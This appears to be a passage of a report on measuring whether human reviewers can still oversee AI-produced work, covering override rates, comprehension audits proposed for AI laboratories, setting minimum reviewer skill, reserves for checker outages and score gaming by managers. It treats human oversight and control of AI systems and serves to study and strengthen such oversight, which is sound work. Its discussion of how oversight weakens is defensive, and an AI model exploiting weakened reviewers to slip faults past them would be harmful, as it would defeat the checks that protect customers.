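In this example, the override rate is the same whether the AI has improved or the reviewers have become weaker, but half as many faults get through as before in the first case and three times as many in the second. Hidden tests can distinguish the two cases, because reviewers would still catch 80% of the hidden errors if only the AI had improved, but 40% if they had become weaker.

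AI laboratories publish similar figures. Bodkin and colleagues note that OpenAI reports how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths. They object that this rate doesn't distinguish people who understand the AI's code from people who just ask for another attempt when the output looks wrong. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has proposed a threshold at which its indicators would trigger limits on AI research.

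As on a formal test, *time per review* can fall because reviewers have become more skilled or because they are skimming. It can also fall because the changes are smaller. It is most useful for spotting extreme cases. If someone approves a 600-line change in 40 seconds, they almost certainly haven't read it. A long review time is weaker evidence of a good review, since the reviewer may have been confused or away from their desk.

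*Agreement between reviewers* can stay high even when they miss most of the faults. Suppose two reviewers work independently, each catching 80% of faulty changes and rejecting 2% of sound ones. When 1 change in 50 is faulty, they agree on 95.5% of all changes. If each later catches only 40% of faulty changes, they still agree on 95.2%, because nearly all changes are sound and both reviewers usually approve those.

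The company can learn more by looking only at genuine faults. If a second reviewer independently finds 15 faults in a sample and the first reviewer had found 12 of those, the first probably catches about 80% of faults. This estimate is too high if some faults are so subtle that both reviewers tend to miss them. The method also takes a lot of work, because a second reviewer who catches 80% of faults would have to check more than 900 changes to find 15.

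The second reviewer also must not see the first reviewer's verdict. Houston's firearms examiners usually see a colleague's notes when they check that colleague's conclusions. Hundl and colleagues report that when the laboratory hid the notes in 40 cases, the two examiners initially disagreed in eight.

### Comprehension audits

Because people can approve work they don't understand, Bodkin and colleagues proposed *comprehension audits* in October 2026, in which staff explain AI-produced research to independent auditors. The auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and study its code and records. They then call in the people responsible at short notice, so that those people don't have time to study the work first.

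The meeting resembles the oral examination of a doctoral thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to analyse it or answer questions. At least one person must be able to explain each important aspect, although nobody has to explain the inner workings of an AI model beyond what the field understands. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A fail pauses any release that depends on the work, but it shouldn't count against anyone's performance review.

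To work out how many audits are needed, suppose a share *p* of all pieces of work would fail. One randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independently chosen pieces all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance is 58%, and it takes 45 audits to reach 90%.

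These figures assume that auditors always recognise a lack of understanding. If they noticed only 70% of failures, the 45 audits would have an 80% chance of finding one instead of 90%. The figures also assume that failures are unrelated, but one team may understand all its projects badly. Auditing several projects from that team would then add less information than the formula implies.

Following a trend also takes more audits than finding one failure. If the share of work that would fail rose from 10% to 25%, the average number of failures in 17 audits would rise from 1.7 to 4.3. But even at the higher rate, 17 audits would turn up three or fewer failures about a third of the time, so a company could easily miss the change from one quarter to the next.

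Unlike a detection test, an audit can show whether anyone understands the work the organisation relies on. Staff need that understanding to repair a system after it fails or to notice that an experiment answers the wrong question. Testers might never think to seed the second kind of problem. Audits also use real work, so there are no test cases to leak. But an audit doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a subtle fault late on a busy afternoon. Also, because one knowledgeable person can answer for the group, a team could keep passing while most of its members lost their skills.

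Nobody has yet validated comprehension audits. Nobody knows whether two groups of auditors would give the same work the same grade, or whether teams that pass let fewer errors through. A company could test the first by having two groups grade the same meetings independently. It could test the second by comparing each team's grade with the share of hidden errors that team catches, but it would need far more teams than the example company has.

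## Setting a minimum level and acting on a decline

A company that tests its reviewers has to decide how far their ability may fall before it must act. Experts can set this minimum by judging what a barely competent reviewer would get right, or the company can calculate it from the harm it wants to prevent. The company should choose both the minimum and the response before it sees the results, because a manager who gets a bad result with a release date approaching will find reasons to put off acting on it.

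### What a barely competent reviewer would get right

Many exam boards set their passing scores with a method that the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971. Expert judges picture someone who is barely good enough to pass and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the passing score. *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Passing Scores* (Cizek, 1996) gives an example in which 13 judges rated 10 questions. At first, the strictest judge expected a borderline candidate to get 82% right and the most lenient expected 57%. In a second round the range narrowed to 63–79%, and the average of 73.8% became a passing score of 8 out of 10.

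Judges often talk between rounds. The University of Edinburgh's *Brief Instructions for Modified Angoff* (2024) tell them to discuss any question on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2, then estimate again independently.

For a test of reviewers, the judges need to estimate two things: how many barely competent reviewers would flag each faulty case, and how many would wrongly flag each sound one. If the averages are 72% and 12%, the minimum is

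d' = z(0.72) − z(0.12) = 0.58 + 1.18 = 1.76.

The imaginary reviewer is the arbitrary part of the method. *Angoff anchor statements* notes that *would* and *should* can mean different things to different judges, and that judges may also be swayed by having to deal with the people who fail. Cizek recounts that the statistician Gene Glass called such standards "blatantly arbitrary" in 1978, and that his opponents replied that a judgement need not be capricious. In 1993, a National Academy of Education report on the American school assessment NAEP called the method "fundamentally flawed", partly because judges seemed unable to imagine the borderline pupil consistently.

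In *Insights into the Angoff method*, Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues (2016) simulated 4,900 panels of judges and found that about 15 judges with mixed expertise gave the most precise results, unless the test was very short. But their simulation assumed that a true passing score exists, which Glass denied. A company with 24 reviewers will struggle to find 15 judges, and it shouldn't recruit them from the team, because if the whole team has lost skill, its idea of "barely competent" has probably fallen too. The company should therefore set this minimum once, on the first version of its fixed series, and keep it.

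Some methods also limit how many people may fail. In Hofstee's method, which Cizek describes, judges name the lowest and highest acceptable passing scores and failure rates, and the final passing score is a compromise that depends on how people did. This is useful for a new exam of unknown difficulty, but it wouldn't work here because the passing score would fall if every reviewer got worse.

### Working back from the harm

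The example company's tool misses about 120 serious errors a year. If the company can tolerate 12 of them reaching customers, its reviewers must catch the other 108, or 90%. If its engineers can re-examine about 60 wrongly flagged changes a week, out of nearly 1,200 sound ones, the tolerable false-alarm rate is 5%. The required sensitivity is then

d' = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 = 2.93.

The limit of 12 errors is the arbitrary part here. Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, but customers and directors can argue about a number of errors more easily than about an imaginary reviewer. The target also has to change with the AI's performance. If the tool misses twice as many errors, reviewers must catch 95% to keep the harm constant, which takes a d' of 3.29. If the tool goes offline, reviewers who catch 90% of all errors will let through ten times as many a week as when it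 is running, so the company needs a separate target for outages.

The d' of 2.93 also applies to errors as they occur at work. The same reviewer would get a lower d' on a test made of unusually hard cases, so the company can't use 2.93 as the minimum score on such a test. It could use hidden errors of ordinary difficulty to estimate which test score corresponds to catching 90% of errors at work, though with 24 reviewers the estimate will be rough.

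The two methods are most useful together. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a reviewer with the judges' minimum d' of 1.76 would catch only about 55% of errors. If the cases are typical of the work, replacing every reviewer below 1.76 would not bring the company to 90%. The company would need reviewers well above the judges' minimum, or another safeguard.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a different kind of minimum, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding of a task that people must retain for their oversight to be more than a formality. Someone above the threshold can check whether an output is right and not just plausible, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop the work or refer it to someone else. Strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another.

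People can meet the minimum level without being able to do the whole job by hand. A software engineer may forget a language's syntax but must still be able to reason about how a program can fail. Lin and colleagues suggest testing engineers without AI, for example by having them diagnose a planted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. One sign that a team has fallen below the minimum is that it can debug only by handing the problem back to the AI.

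Lin and colleagues give no numerical level for their threshold. In response to the objection that it is too abstract, they say that each field has to fill in the details. Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal also lacks an auditing process with binding consequences, and they try to supply one with their comprehension audits.

Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse. Error detection probably has no such threshold. A team whose catch rate falls from 80% to 70% misses 50% more errors, and it misses steadily more as the rate falls further. A sudden collapse is more plausible for the ability to reconstruct how something works, which a company can lose on the day its last expert on the billing system leaves. The company should therefore set separate minimums for catching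 errors, explaining them and referring difficult cases, rather than one minimum for the average.

### Holding more skill than the minimum

Retraining takes time, and skill may go on fading until it works. Gan and Gan calculate how much a team must have in hand when its AI checker fails. Suppose the team needs a skill of 1, 90% of its skill survives each period, and training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later. A team that started at exactly 1 would fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 before any help arrived. To stay at 1 or above, it must start with

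1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

If a share *q* of skill survives each period and new training takes *L* periods to count, the team must hold the required skill divided by *q*^(*L* − 1). With skill measured as d'² minus an untrained baseline of 0.25, the required d' of 2.93 is a skill of 8.31, and the team must hold 11.4, or a d' of 3.41. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the team would have to catch 96% of errors at the start to still catch 90% three periods later.

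The rule assumes that no earlier trainees are about to finish, that the interruption lasts the whole time, and that checking by hand during it does nothing to restore skill. The last assumption is pessimistic, because reviewers would be getting plenty of practice. The multiplier also depends heavily on the survival rate, *q*. It is 1.17 when *q* is 0.95 and 1.95 when *q* is 0.80, and a team of 24 can't measure *q* nearly well enough to tell these apart. Shortening the wait is a safer investment. If outside reviewers could start after two periods instead of four, the multiplier at a *q* of 0.9 would fall from 1.37 to 1.11.

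A slow decline in ordinary work calls for the same early start, so the company needs a warning level above the minimum. The warning level should also allow for chance, because a team whose true average is exactly at the minimum will score above it about half the time. If the standard error of the team's average d' on one test is roughly 0.08, such a team would score below a warning level set 0.14 above the minimum about 95% of the time.

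### How a better checker can leave a weaker fallback

Gan and Gan also simulated how much skill an organisation would choose to maintain. The simulated organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and weighs it against the cost of practice and training. The table shows the share of errors it detects with three different AI checkers, at a 5% false-alarm rate. These figures come from a model with invented settings, not from measurements of a real organisation.

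| AI checker | Routine practice kept | Checker working | Checker first fails | 5 periods later | 10 periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the best checker, the organisation detects almost everything until the checker fails, and then detects little more than untrained people would (12.6%). This happens even though nobody in the model is careless or shortsighted. Human skill adds less to detection when the checker is good, so paying for practice no longer seems worthwhile. In the model, giving untrained people one unit of skill raises detection from 47% to 59% with the weakest checker, but only from 99.1% to 99.4% with the best one.

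The better checker is still the better choice on average, because over a long run that includes outages, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. This assumes errors are no more common during outages than at other times. If a faulty system update disabled the checker and also introduced errors, the weak fallback would matter more.

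The result does not always hold. Some tools make expertise more valuable, for instance by drawing attention to something only an expert can interpret. The result can also fail when the organisation tolerates very few false alarms (under about 2.3%) and the checker is too weak to detect half of the errors without skilled people. If people served only as a backup for the checker, improving it would not by itself reduce the value of their skill. And if skill fades slowly, or inexpensive exercises preserve it, people can remain a capable fallback even when the checker is good. The model assumes that people lose 15% of their skill each period and that the checker is down a fifth of the time, but real values could be very different.

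An organisation can avoid the problem by committing to a minimum level of skill. In the simulation, requiring enough skill to detect 50% of errors during any outage adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15% with the best. Even with that addition, the best checker costs a third less overall than the intermediate one. These results give no reason to refuse a better tool, but they suggest spending part of the savings on maintaining people's skills.

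### Responses to a decline

Before acting on a decline, the company should check whether a harder test, heavier workloads or lower effort caused it, since more practice would fix none of these. If reviewers have lost skill, the most direct remedy is to set aside time for practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI, rotate between assisted and unassisted work, and record their own verdict before they see the system's. The company needs evidence that this practice improves unaided scores on new cases. A trial that gave the practice to a randomly chosen half of the team would reliably detect only improvements of about 0.5 or more in d', so the company may have to pool results with other companies.

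*Retraining* suits a decline in how well reviewers catch one type of error. To judge whether it worked, the company should test people on unfamiliar cases of that type some months later. It also needs a comparison group, because the lowest scorers tend to improve even without retraining. On the company's 200-case test, a reviewer who scored 0.40 below the team's average would typically score only about 0.26 below it next time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. One miss justifies a break at most, since a reviewer who catches 80% of errors will miss one in five.

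Adding a second reviewer can help quickly, but usually by less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. In Danish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Screening mammography* reports that the first readers caught 65.6% of cancers, the second readers 61.6%, and the two together, after reaching a consensus, 72.0%. If their misses had been unrelated, at least one of them would have caught 87%. Readers probably miss many of the same cancers, and a consensus can also overrule the one who was right. Two reviewers who have lost the same skill won't help each other much, so before doubling its reviewing costs, the company should have pairs judge the same test cases independently and count how many faults each pair catches.

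Reviewers can also *accept more false alarms*, which takes effect at once. At a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the simulated organisation with the best checker detects 50.6% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 21.5%. The d' needed to catch 90% of errors falls from 2.93 to 2.12, the level a reviewer with 80% hits and 10% false alarms already has. The example company would have about 175 more wrongly flagged changes a week. The company needs evidence that reviewers can become more suspicious on request without losing sensitivity, and that somebody has time to examine what they flag, because otherwise a tired colleague will approve the flagged changes without examining them properly.

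*Delaying or suspending* the work protects customers even when nobody is competent to review it, provided the delay is itself safe. It usually is for a software feature but may not be for a security repair. The company should know how long it would take to restore the tool or find qualified help, and who has the authority to stop a release. Under Bodkin and colleagues' strict plan for AI laboratories, the pause after a failed comprehension audit lasts until auditors verify that people understand the work. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

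If reviewers still can't reach the minimum, Lin and colleagues recommend that the organisation redesign how people work with the AI, narrow the reviewer's role, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. Leaving the reviewer in place with a warning would give the organisation someone to blame without improving oversight.

### When a company can let a skill go

Some skills aren't worth maintaining, because under Gan and Gan's rule the required reserve of human skill is zero if the remaining safeguards meet the target alone. For example, a backup checker with a d' of 2.93 would catch 90% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate without help from reviewers. If the company can safely stop all releases during an outage, it may not need a backup checker either.

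The backup has to work when the main tool doesn't. Two checkers built on the same AI model may go offline together or miss the same faults, so the company should score the backup on errors that the main tool has missed. It should also switch the main tool off occasionally to check that the backup still works. Even with a working backup, a few people must keep the skill to write the test cases, establish the right answers and notice if the backup gets worse. If 20 of 24 reviewers lose the skill, the loss is easy to reverse while the other four can teach it. If all 24 lose it, the company will have to hire people who learned it elsewhere, and there may be few of them left.

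### Once scores have consequences

People behave differently when a bad result has consequences for them. Mitchell and colleagues mention Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. If the company rewards high scores, managers will train reviewers on the error types in the blueprint and neglect the rest. Scores would rise while reviewers got no better at catching other errors. The company can check for this by hiding errors in ordinary work, using a few types that appear in neither the test nor the training.

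Another way to raise the average is to keep weak reviewers away. If the four weakest of 24 have an average d' of 1.50 and miss the session because they are said to be too busy, a team that really averages 2.02 will report 2.12. Bodkin and colleagues address the same temptation by treating an overdue audit much like a failed one, with the same restrictions until it takes place. The company could likewise stop anyone who has missed two sessions from approving changes alone, and publish the number of absentees with every result.

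Test scores vary partly by chance, so no rule can both pass every reviewer who is just above the minimum and catch every reviewer who is just below it. On a test of 200 cases, a reviewer whose true d' is 0.2 above the minimum will score below it about 18% of the time. If all 24 reviewers were that good, about four would wrongly fail each session. Acting only after two failures in a row reduces the risk for each person to about 3%, but then a reviewer whose true d' is 0.2 below the minimum has a one-in-three chance of not being flagged. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* raises the same problem for doctors whose results a health system compares with a fixed cut-off, since a doctor who screens few patients will have an imprecise score.

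Team results are more precise than individual ones and don't threaten anyone in particular, but an average can hide people who need help. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms and caught 84% of cancers on average, with individuals ranging from 63% to 97%. Much of that spread could be luck, because each radiologist saw only about 30 cancers. But the share of healthy women they correctly cleared also varied, from 34% to 85%, and luck can't explain that. Differences that large would matter to customers of the example company, where only one reviewer checks most changes.

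When a reviewer has spent three years approving changes at the pace the company demanded, the company shares responsibility for a low score. It should use team results to decide on changes to staffing, tools and practice time, and give individual results privately to the reviewer and whoever plans the training. It should take someone off solo reviewing only after repeated low scores, backed by separate evidence such as missed hidden errors. That person could return through a period of supervised work, as reactor operators do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that data gathered to support oversight can end up in performance evaluations, so the company should commit in writing not to use it that way.

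The people who run the test also face pressure. Bodkin and colleagues point out that internal auditors may feel obliged to approve a scheduled release, while external auditors may depend on the laboratory for income or continued access. They think the best protection is mandatory audits by an outsider the laboratory did not choose. However, outside auditors cost more and need time to learn the laboratory's code and conventions.

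If the company uses the test only to plan training, in-house testers are good enough and probably write better test cases. If a result can stop a release or remove a reviewer, someone outside the department should control the minimum score, approve every exception and see the results at the same time as the manager. Independent approval of exceptions matters most, because a manager can leave the minimum unchanged for years and still excuse every team that misses it.
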